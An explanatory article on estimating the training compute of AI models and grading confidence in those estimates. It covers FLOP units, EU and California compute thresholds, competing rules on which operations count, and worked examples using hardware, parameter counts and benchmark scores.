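# How to Grade Confidence in Estimates of AI Training Compute

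## What a training-compute estimate is and why it needs a confidence grade

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. It lets people compare models of very different kinds and ages on one scale, and researchers, forecasters and lawmakers use it as a rough guide to how capable a model is likely to be. Most leading developers keep the number secret, so analysts estimate it from published details, hardware specifications, press reports and test scores. Some of these estimates are accurate to within a factor of two, while others could be wrong by a factor of thirty. A confidence grade is a label, such as "Confident" or "Speculative", that an analyst gives an estimate to show how far off it might be.

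### Operations, parameters, tokens and chips

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, and the two units are easy to confuse because many writers use "FLOPs" for both. The counts are so large that analysts write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. The Nvidia V100, a chip that many laboratories used around 2020, has a top speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s, according to *Estimation*, a documentation page from Epoch AI, the nonprofit research institute that keeps the largest public database of AI models. At that speed, one V100 would need about 2,500 years to perform 10^25 operations.

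Those operations are used to adjust a model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A language model learns them from text that software has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, and the computer compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the parameters to improve later predictions. Processing each token uses the parameters, so the total number of operations grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens.

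The 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Epoch AI estimates that training the paper's model took about 7×10^18 FLOP, based on its 213 million parameters and 300,000 training steps of 25,000 tokens each. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5×10^26 FLOP, some seventy million times as much.

Developers train models in phases. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives a simplified account in which a developer builds a large computer, uses it to pre-train a model on a huge, unstructured body of data, and then draws out the model's latent abilities with techniques such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Pre-training is the long first phase, in which the model learns to predict tokens. The later phases are called post-training. Fine-tuning is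 further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), says models learn from reinforcement learning to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

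Developers train models on specialised chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, often using many thousands at once. The manufacturer publishes a peak speed for each chip, but no real training run reaches it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves, typically about 30 to 50% for large runs, according to Epoch AI. An outsider who knew exactly how many chips a developer used, and for how long, would still have to guess the utilisation.

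### Forecasts and laws

Forecasters follow training compute because training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Forecasters extrapolate from trends like this one. Epoch AI expects, for example, that tens to hundreds of models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by 2030. Errors in the underlying figures carry over into such projections. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold error in one model's compute equals about 17 months of growth.

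Compute is an imperfect guide to capability because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that much of the recent improvement in AI had come from algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that a legal threshold at that level would miss some capable models.

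Legislators chose compute thresholds anyway. Under *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act (in the European Commission's consolidated text), regulators presume that a general-purpose model belongs in the category "with systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The threshold creates only a presumption, and the Commission can also place a model below it in the category on other grounds.

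When a model crosses the threshold, its provider takes on extra duties. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists notifying the Commission, assessing and mitigating risks, reporting incidents and protecting the model against cyberattack. *Article 55*, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, requires the provider to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. An amendment of July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but left these duties unchanged, as the National Law Review noted in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The threshold may change, because the Commission can amend it and is reviewing it.

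California set its threshold ten times higher in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the AGORA archive's copy of the act, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

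Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks they see in their internal use of the models. Each violation can cost such a company up to $1 million, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

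Two details of these regimes make estimates more important. First, SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it begins training a model on which it intends to spend that much compute. For the EU, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* that providers notify regulators when they commit resources to pre-training. At these stages, even the developer can only forecast its total. Second, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and it must consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model falls under them.

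### Who produces the figures

Developers know their training-compute figures best, and some state them in their papers. Most large laboratories now withhold them for competitive reasons, or release details so vague that they fit a wide range of values, such as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points.

Most outsiders use figures from Epoch AI, whose database held more than 3,700 models in November 2026. If the developer has published a figure, Epoch AI's staff copy it. Otherwise they estimate it from the model's design and training data, or from the hardware and the length of the training run. If those details are also missing, they may infer it from the model's scores on standard tests. The evidence can be weak. For example, the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 depends on second-hand reports about the chips and the training time.

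Regulators mostly receive figures from others and have to judge whether a declared total is plausible. They also have to consider runs that nobody declared. Erben and colleagues discuss several checks, including comparing results from different measurement methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. Independent analysts also publish estimates, often on blogs and forums, and their calculations can be as detailed as an institute's.

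### Why errors multiply

An estimate of training compute is nearly always a product, such as the number of chips times their speed times the duration of the run, or the size of the model times the amount of text it was trained on. If one factor is off by some ratio, the estimate is off by the same ratio. For example, if utilisation could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the highest estimate is five-thirds of the lowest, whether the run took 10^20 FLOP or 10^26. When several factors are uncertain, their ratios multiply, so a few modest errors in the same direction produce a large one.

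A recent case shows how quickly this happens. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic pre-trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3×10^26 FLOP. After the company's December 2026 statement, he reworked the guess around a total four times lower in the thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). He reduced his assumed number of active parameters (those that work on any given token) from 650 billion to about 450 billion, and his assumed number of training tokens per parameter from 120 to 60. Neither assumption changed by more than a factor of two. But if the number of tokens is a fixed multiple of the number of parameters, an error in the parameter count enters the product twice, and 1.44 × 1.44 × 2 is about 4.2. The old guess was well above California's threshold, and the new one, roughly 7×10^25, is below it. Anthropic has not published the true figure,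 so the second guess may be wrong as well.

Because the errors are ratios, analysts plot training compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same amount. The step from 10^24 to 10^25 is as long as the step from 10^25 to 10^26, and each is one order of magnitude. Half a step is a factor of about 3.2. A logarithmic scale is also the only practical way to fit the data on a page. On an ordinary axis one metre long, with Grok 4 at the far end, the 2017 transformer would be about 14 billionths of a metre from zero.

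Suppose an analyst publishes a figure of 3×10^25 FLOP and describes it as accurate "within 3×". The range runs from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate, or roughly 10^25 to 9×10^25. On an ordinary scale, it extends 2×10^25 below the estimate and 6×10^25 above it. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate is in the middle, because its base-ten logarithm is about 25.48 and the range extends about 0.48 in each direction, from 25.00 to 25.95. Reading "within 3×" as "plus or minus three times the figure" is a mistake, since it would put the lower end below zero.

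Ranges like this one are usually 90% intervals, meaning the analyst expects the true value to fall inside nine times out of ten. Epoch AI's three grades, Confident, Likely and Speculative, correspond to ranges extending a factor of about 3, 10 and 30 either side of the estimate. What a reader can conclude from an estimate of 3×10^25 therefore depends on its grade. If it is graded Confident, the model is probably above the European threshold and almost certainly below the Californian one. If it is graded Speculative, the range runs from about 10^24 to 9×10^26, and a regulator could conclude very little because both thresholds are well inside it.

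An analyst can justify a confidence grade using the developer's disclosures, the error bars published with the estimate, and a changelog, and a reader can use the same three to check the grade. The disclosures determine what is known about the training run, and they range from a full set of inputs to a single upper bound. The error bars show how wrong the estimate could be. The changelog is a dated public record of revisions, which shows how earlier estimates have changed and why.

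## Deciding which operations count

Suppose a developer spends 5×10^25 FLOP on pre-training a language model, 2×10^25 on reinforcement learning, and 4×10^25 on running an older model to write training text, which it keeps private. Three analysts with full access to the developer's logs could correctly report the new model's training compute as 5×10^25 FLOP (pre-training only), 7×10^25 FLOP (adding reinforcement learning), and 1.1×10^26 FLOP (also adding the writing of the text).

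Training compute has no true value until the analyst decides which operations count, so an error bar cannot cover differences between definitions. The analyst therefore has to choose a definition before grading any estimate.

The choice of which operations to count mattered less when pre-training used far more compute than everything after it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) roughly estimates that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's language model Llama 3 405B took about 3.5×10^23 FLOP, or 1% of pre-training. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, it estimates that post-training took roughly 20% of the compute.

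### Three sets of rules

Epoch AI's total for each model includes pre-training and any pre-trained base models that the developer used as components. Fine-tuning compute goes in a separate column. Epoch AI counts training as fine-tuning if the developer describes it that way, or if it clearly starts from a pre-trained model and forms a distinct phase. Its *Estimation* page has no explicit rule for reinforcement learning. Under the "distinct phase" test, reinforcement learning would probably go in the fine-tuning column, which would make the main figure for the invented model 5×10^25. Anyone comparing Epoch AI's figure for a reasoning model with someone else's should check what Epoch AI's entry includes.

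The rules that matter for European law are in annex A.1 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which gives two definitions. For an ordinary general-purpose model, training compute is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". To decide whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk category, the provider must use cumulative training compute, which also includes all other compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The same model can therefore have two correct totals. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

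Erben and colleagues start by including all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the released model. In doubtful cases, they count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. They wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

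| Operation | Epoch AI | European Commission (cumulative) | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | No explicit rule; fine-tuning has its own column | Counts | Counts, including the model's own attempts |
| Generating private synthetic data | No explicit rule | Counts | Does not count if the data are reusable |
| Generating public synthetic data | No explicit rule | Does not count | Does not count if the data are reusable |
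| Discarded samples | No explicit rule | Count if the data are private | Do not count if the data are reusable |
| Distillation | No explicit rule | Teacher's training does not count | Teacher's training does not count; its labelling does |
| Reward models | No explicit rule | Their training does not count | Training of a frozen model does not count |
| Merged weights | Pre-trained components count | Training of all the combined weights counts | Shared base counts once; separate training adds to it |
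| Failed runs | No explicit rule | Exploratory research does not count | Do not count |
| Numerical precision | No adjustment | No adjustment | No adjustment, with an exception for one-bit models |
| One multiply-add | Two FLOP | Two FLOP, by implication | Two FLOP, by implication |

The European Commission can amend or withdraw its guidelines, but there is no sign that it did so in 2026. On 25 August 2026 its page for the guidelines still offered only the version of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, dates guidelines on general-purpose models to April and July 2026, but it describes the same criterion of 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model, so the dates are probably errors. The Commission's AI Office has published answers to common questions about the compute thresholds, and the summary in the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations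 for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* mentions no change to which operations count.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses compute both to produce the model's attempts and to update its parameters on them, and counting only the updates can miss nearly all of that compute. Erben and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, less than 1% of the total. They count both because the games depended on the state of the model at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different model.

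The same reasoning applies to a language model that learns from its own attempts. The Commission's annex does not mention these attempts by name, but its general rule covers them because they contribute to the model's capabilities.

Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless a regulator asks for it. In the invented example, reinforcement learning accounts for 29% of the total of 7×10^25 operations, so the developer would have to track it in detail. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that they have little insight into how developers run reinforcement learning for reasoning, so this is one of the less settled parts of their scheme.

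### The dispute over synthetic data

Synthetic data are training examples that a model has generated. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate them whenever the data are reusable. They argue that such data remain useful for training other models, so generating them is more like building a dataset than training a model. Auditors would also struggle to tell which examples in a dataset came from a model, let alone which model.

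Another difficulty is that developers often generate many samples and keep only the best. One developer might keep one answer in ten and another one in a hundred, so the same finished example could have taken very different amounts of compute to produce. Some datasets also draw on many sources, such as UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers that used 17 models, many of whose developers have not disclosed their compute. Erben and colleagues also want to avoid treating a company that generates its own data differently from one that acquires it elsewhere.

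The Commission starts from Recital 111 in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, which includes "synthetic data generation" in cumulative compute, alongside pre-training and fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues concede that this wording counts against their recommendation. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider must count the compute used to generate any synthetic data that are not publicly accessible, including rejected samples. If a model generates 100 samples and the provider trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the provider needed all of them to find the ten.

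That rule deals with rejected samples for a developer that kept its logs, but it does little for a developer that bought a private dataset or an outsider who has never seen the data. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because they may be indistinguishable from other public material, so it accepts part of the auditing argument.

Under the Commission's rule, a model's total is lower if the developer's synthetic data are public, although the model is the same. Under the study's rule, a developer could use more compute to generate reusable data than to train the model, and report none of the compute used for generation. The Commission's rule applies to notifications under the AI Act, since the recital is explicit and the Commission enforces the Act. The study's rule is easier to apply when comparing models from the outside, but it will understate the compute behind models that learned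 largely from private synthetic data.

### Teachers, reward models and merged weights

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". Neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues would add the teacher's training compute to the student's total. If a developer used 3×10^26 FLOP to train a teacher and 2×10^24 to train its student, the student's total would not include the 3×10^26, even if the student had picked up much of the teacher's skill.

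If the teacher model writes ordinary text for the student, the compute used to generate that text counts under the Commission's synthetic-data rule when the text is private. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate reusable text. They would include the teacher's compute when it supplies "soft labels", the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, as the student trains. They still list distillation among the problems that need more thought.

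Reward models score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train them. Erben and colleagues also leave this out if the reward model is frozen, meaning that it no longer changes, and count only the compute used to run it. If two models train against each other and improve together, Erben and colleagues count the training compute of both.

Erben and colleagues work through preference training on Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI. In preference training, a strong model grades pairs of answers, and the developer trains its own model to favour the better answer in each pair. Erben and colleagues leave out the compute used to produce the answers and grades, which other developers could reuse. They count the training itself and the step in which an earlier copy of the model assigns probabilities to the answers. The total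 is 8 operations × 150 million tokens × 405 billion parameters, or about 5×10^20 FLOP. That is roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 4×10^25 FLOP used to train the original model, yet the model's average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Including preference training therefore makes no practical difference to the model's total training compute, which does not reflect the improvement.

Combining existing models can produce a much larger disagreement. Suppose a developer assembles a new model from ten others, each trained separately with 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines require the provider to include the compute behind all the weights it combines, which gives at least 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component of such a model, which gives 10^25 FLOP. They reason that combining models mostly draws on abilities the components already have. They accept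 that a developer could use their rule to hide compute, and suggest that regulators reconsider it if that happens.

### Failed runs and units

Developers run many experiments that never become part of a released model. Erben and colleagues leave out discarded branches of training. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as compute used for exploratory research or failed attempts to generate data. By that logic, an abandoned training run does not count either, unless the developer reuses its weights or data.

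An estimate based on chips and hours includes everything that ran on those chips. The analyst usually cannot separate the failures from the run that succeeded, which makes any rule about counting failures harder to apply.

All three rule sets count an operation as one FLOP regardless of its numerical precision. Chips can work with shorter, less precise numbers, and halving the length typically doubles the speed. Erben and colleagues justify the rule by noting that models with equal FLOP counts perform almost equally well at different precisions.

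They make an exception for models such as BitNet, whose weights have only one bit each, and suggest counting about 0.16 operations per parameter per token instead of the usual 6. But they derive that figure from the energy each operation uses, so it does not fit well with their rule that all operations count equally.

The last convention is whether to count a multiplication and an addition as one operation or two when a chip performs them together, as chips often do. Some papers count the pair as one operation, but Epoch AI counts it as two FLOP, in line with how manufacturers usually state chip speeds. The Commission and Erben and colleagues don't state their choice, but both use the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, which assumes two. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out the corrections to the parameters takes about twice as many operations,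 which brings the total to about six. An analyst who mistakes a count of these pairs for a count of FLOP will report half the correct figure.

### The same model against a threshold

All three totals for the invented model are well above the European threshold of 10^25, but only some exceed California's threshold of 10^26. California's act counts reinforcement learning, so the total under that law is at least 7×10^25, and whether the law covers the developer depends on whether generating training text counts as training.

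The same problem could arise in Europe. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 because they think the present one captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments have pressed for an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one as of 9 April 2026. If the Commission adopted the 10^26 threshold, the invented model would exceed it under the Commission's own counting rules but not under those of Erben and colleagues.

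A model a tenth of the size would have the same trouble with today's European threshold, with totals of 5×10^24, 7×10^24 and 1.1×10^25.

The highest total is 2.2 times the lowest, even without any measurement error. That gap is much larger than the 30% error the Commission allows providers, and on a logarithmic scale it is about 70% of the distance from a Confident estimate to the edge of its range. An analyst who later switches definitions will also appear to correct the estimate, even without new evidence.

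Stating the scope beside the figure avoids most of this confusion. The statement should name the phases the analyst counted, the large items left out and the conventions for units. It should also give the size of each omitted item, or say that it is unknown, so that readers can convert the figure to another definition. For the invented model, an analyst following the study's rules could write:

> The estimate of 7×10^25 FLOP covers pre-training and reinforcement learning of the released model, including the attempts the model generates during reinforcement learning. It excludes private synthetic-data generation (4×10^25 FLOP), teacher and reward-model training, and abandoned runs. It counts one multiply-add as 2 FLOP and does not adjust for precision.

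## Estimating the figure and its error

The likely error in an estimate of training compute is around 10% when the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data, but a factor of ten or more when outsiders have only leaks or test scores.

### Counting the operations

For most language models, the formula is:

> training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six operations per parameter are two for the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and four for the backward pass, in which the computer traces the prediction error back through the model's layers. The backward pass takes twice as many operations because, at each layer, the computer works out how the layer's parameters should change and also passes the error back to the layer before, and each of these calculations is the same size as the forward one. If a developer freezes some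 parameters, the computer can skip working out their changes, and Erben and colleagues count four operations for those instead of six.

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test of the formula because it is dense, meaning every token passes through all 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 4.05×10^11 × 1.56×10^13, or 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed count of 4.06×10^25 FLOP, about 7% higher.

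The gap comes from attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. The compute for this step depends on passage length as well as the number of parameters, and comes to roughly 6 × layers × width × passage length for each token, where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 405B model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Attention therefore adds about 4% to the compute for each token in a passage of 8,192 tokens, and about 67% in a passage of 131,072 tokens. Meta used the long passages for only about 5% of training, so the overall gap is small. A developer that trained mainly on passages of more than 100,000 tokens would need the detailed count.

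The formula can overestimate compute for small, old models. It gives 9.6×10^18 FLOP for the 2017 transformer, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0×10^18. Epoch AI estimates that about 62 million of that model's 213 million parameters are in tables that convert words into numbers, and looking up an entry takes no arithmetic. In Llama 3.1 405B, the equivalent table holds about 0.5% of the parameters.

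A much larger mistake is possible with a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion total parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Using the active parameters in the formula gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Using the total gives 6.0×10^25, which is 18 times too high and wrongly puts the model above the European threshold.

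The formula is accurate enough for almost any purpose when the developer publishes the inputs. Most of the error in outsiders' operation counts comes from guessing the number of active parameters or tokens. The analyst also has to apply the formula to each phase of training. For reinforcement learning, the formula covers only the updates, so the analyst has to add the operations used to generate the model's attempts.

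### Multiplying chips by time

The hardware-based formula needs no information about the model itself:

> training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, a 2020 model from OpenAI that generates images. OpenAI said that training one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, where one V100-day is one V100 chip running for a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, and the V100's peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s. OpenAI did not report the utilisation, so Epoch AI assumed 30%, which gives:

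> 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25×10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1×10^21 FLOP

At 50% utilisation the estimate would be 1.35×10^22. OpenAI did not state the number format either. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers because a large company was likely to be using them in 2020, whereas most models before 2019 used 32-bit numbers, which chips process more slowly.

Utilisation is usually the main source of error when the hardware is known. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60%, wider than Epoch AI's 30 to 50%. An analyst can narrow this range by finding a similar run. Meta reached 43% on 8,192 H100 chips, 41% on 16,384, and 38% on the same 16,384 when it switched to very long passages. For LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model, *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates 49% on 2,048 A100s. Chips failed about every three hours during Llama 3's training, but Erben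 and colleagues cite an estimate that this reduced utilisation by only about 1%.

The chip count can also mislead. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on a cluster of about 24,000 chips but used at most 16,384 of them for the run. An outsider who assumed that the run used the whole cluster would have overestimated the compute by half.

If nobody has reported the number of chips, the site's power supply can give a rough estimate. Epoch AI estimates a training run's power draw by multiplying the power of each chip by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by about 1.08 for cooling and other overheads. An H100 uses 700 watts, so each one needs about 1.4 kilowatts in all. A site that draws 100 megawatts could therefore power about 73,000 H100s. This is an upper limit on the chips available for a run, since the developer may use some of them for other work.

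Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators. Developers are less secretive about their chips than about model designs and datasets, and the method works for any training technique, including ones that the simple formula doesn't fit. But it can't count work that the developer paid another company to do on that company's chips.

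### Both methods on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 to check one method against the other. Pre-training took 2,664,000 chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about 54 days. The company's later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), gives a figure of about 250 billion FLOP per token for training, while the simple formula gives 222 billion. Attention accounts for nearly all of the difference.

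The later figure brings the operation count to 3.7×10^24 FLOP. Dividing by the chip time gives an average speed of about 386 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Whether that is good or poor utilisation depends on which peak speed the analyst compares it with. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit number format, but kept each component's inputs and outputs in BF16, a 16-bit format. The H800's peak is about 988 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and about twice that in FP8.

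| What the operation count includes | Pre-training FLOP | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3×10^24 | 35% | 17% |
| The same, plus attention to earlier tokens | 3.7×10^24 | 39% | 20% |
| The same, plus attention to all tokens in the passage | 4.1×10^24 | 44% | 22% |

The last two rows differ because some software computes, or at least counts, comparisons with later tokens even though the model doesn't use them. Zhao and colleagues report both versions, 38.9% and 43.7%, both measured against the BF16 peak.

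Suppose that DeepSeek had published only its chip hours and the fact that it used FP8. Erben and colleagues advise using the peak speed for the format the developer trained in. An analyst who followed that advice and assumed the usual 30 to 50% utilisation would estimate 5.7×10^24 to 9.5×10^24 FLOP, and that whole range is too high. With the BF16 peak, the range would be 2.8×10^24 to 4.7×10^24 FLOP, which contains all three operation counts.

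The usual utilisation figures come largely from runs, such as Meta's, that developers measured against a 16-bit peak. Anyone who borrows a utilisation figure therefore has to use the peak it was measured against.

Checking one method against the other can be circular, because developers work out their utilisation by counting the operations per token and dividing the resulting speed by the chip's peak. Multiplying DeepSeek's reported 38.9% by the chip hours and the peak matches the operation count almost exactly, but only because the 38.9% was derived from that count. The chip hours do provide a real check on the token count. Zhao and colleagues report a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day, at which 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, the same as the chip hours imply.

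### GPT-4 and the use of leaks

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, training data or hardware. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats. Over 95 days, 25,000 of them would perform 6.4×10^25 FLOP at full speed, or 1.9×10^25 to 3.2×10^25 at 30 to 50% utilisation. Allowing for the full 90 to 100 days widens the range slightly, to between 1.8×10^25 and 3.4×10^25.

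The low end of the utilisation range seems more plausible. LLaMA 65B reached 49% on the same type of chip, but with a twelfth as many, and Meta's utilisation fell a little when it doubled the number of chips for Llama 3.

The range spans less than a factor of two, which makes the estimate look more reliable than it is. It allows for uncertainty about utilisation and a little about duration, but none about the leak itself. The figure of 25,000 chips is no more certain for appearing in several publications, since Erben and colleagues, for example, also took it from SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI gives estimates of this kind its lowest grade because they depend on a leak, even though the arithmetic is simple.

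Extrapolating from earlier models is riskier still. Each GPT release up to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Continuing that trend would have put GPT-5's pre-training at about 10^27 FLOP, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5.

### Inferring compute from test scores

If there are no usable leaks, Epoch AI may impute the compute from benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

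1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models whose training compute is known. The benchmarks might include MMLU, which tests general knowledge, GPQA, which asks hard science questions, and BigCodeBench, which tests programming.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates the score to the training compute.
3. Find the unknown model's score on each curve and read off the matching compute.
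4. Hold back some of the scores and check that the results remain reasonable.
5. Combine the results with anything else known about the developer's computing resources.

Compute estimates based on a benchmark score are less accurate where the S-shaped curve is flatter. Suppose that on the steep part, ten times more compute adds 20 points to the score. A two-point error in the score then shifts the estimate by a tenth of an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.3. Near the top, where models get almost everything right, ten times more compute might add only four points, and the same error would shift the estimate by half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.2. A benchmark that leading models have nearly solved is therefore of little use for estimating their compute, which is one reason to use many benchmarks.

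There is good evidence that the relationship holds within a single family of models. Before training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta trained a series of small models with up to 10^22 FLOP and used them, together with its Llama 2 models, to predict the large model's score on the ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. The prediction extrapolated over nearly four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low. But Meta was using its own data and design, while an outsider has to assume that the unknown model turns compute into test scores about as efficiently as the reference models do.

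That assumption goes out of date quickly. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, compared models of the same size released at different times and found that scores rose by about two percentage points a month on the hardest version of GPQA and about 0.6 on MMLU. Li controlled for the number of parameters, not training compute, but the consequence is similar. If newer models score higher with the same compute, a curve fitted to older models will overestimate their compute. This is consistent with a remark by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that much recent progress came from algorithms.

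Epoch AI tries to limit the problem by choosing similar models for comparison. When it applied the method to leading language models from 2024, it fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

Imputed figures can also make a study circular. If a researcher tests how well training compute predicts test scores and includes models with imputed compute, the relationship will look stronger than the evidence supports, because Epoch AI imputed those figures from a curve relating compute to scores. Epoch AI says that such studies should leave these models out, and its database records the estimation method for each model so that users can filter them.

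Regulators could use test scores to spot-check developers' declarations, as Erben and colleagues suggest. But a developer can train or prompt a model to do badly on a test, which would make its compute look lower.

### Inferring size from obscure facts

Li's main proposal is to estimate a closed model's parameter count from how many obscure facts it knows. A model can't work out the year a small museum opened, so it has to have stored the answer. Earlier research suggests that a model can store only about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so better training methods should do little to raise a small model's score on such questions.

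Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty with the help of language models and public databases. The harder ones cover facts such as the founding year of a sports club or the specialism of a little-known computer scientist. Li tested 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and scores barely changed with release date among models of the same size. A closed model's score therefore gives an approximate size. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% correctly, which corresponds to 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

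To see how far off such estimates might be, Li left out each of the 93 models in turn and predicted its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% interval extends about a factor of 3.2 either way.

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, with an interval of about 3.2 to 29 trillion (3× either way). Two researchers re-ran the analysis in a LessWrong post, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They found that Li's code rounded negative scores up to zero on each tier, contrary to the paper's description. This raised the scores of small models, which tend to guess and lose points for wrong answers. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or incorrect. Fixing both problems lowered the GPT-5.5 estimate to about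 1.5 trillion, well below the first interval. They had little confidence in the new estimate either, and took the change as evidence that the method was too sensitive to such choices.

Li agreed with much of the criticism and showed that the method's estimate for GPT-5.5 could range from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule and reference models. Li concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 faulty questions and emphasises ranges.

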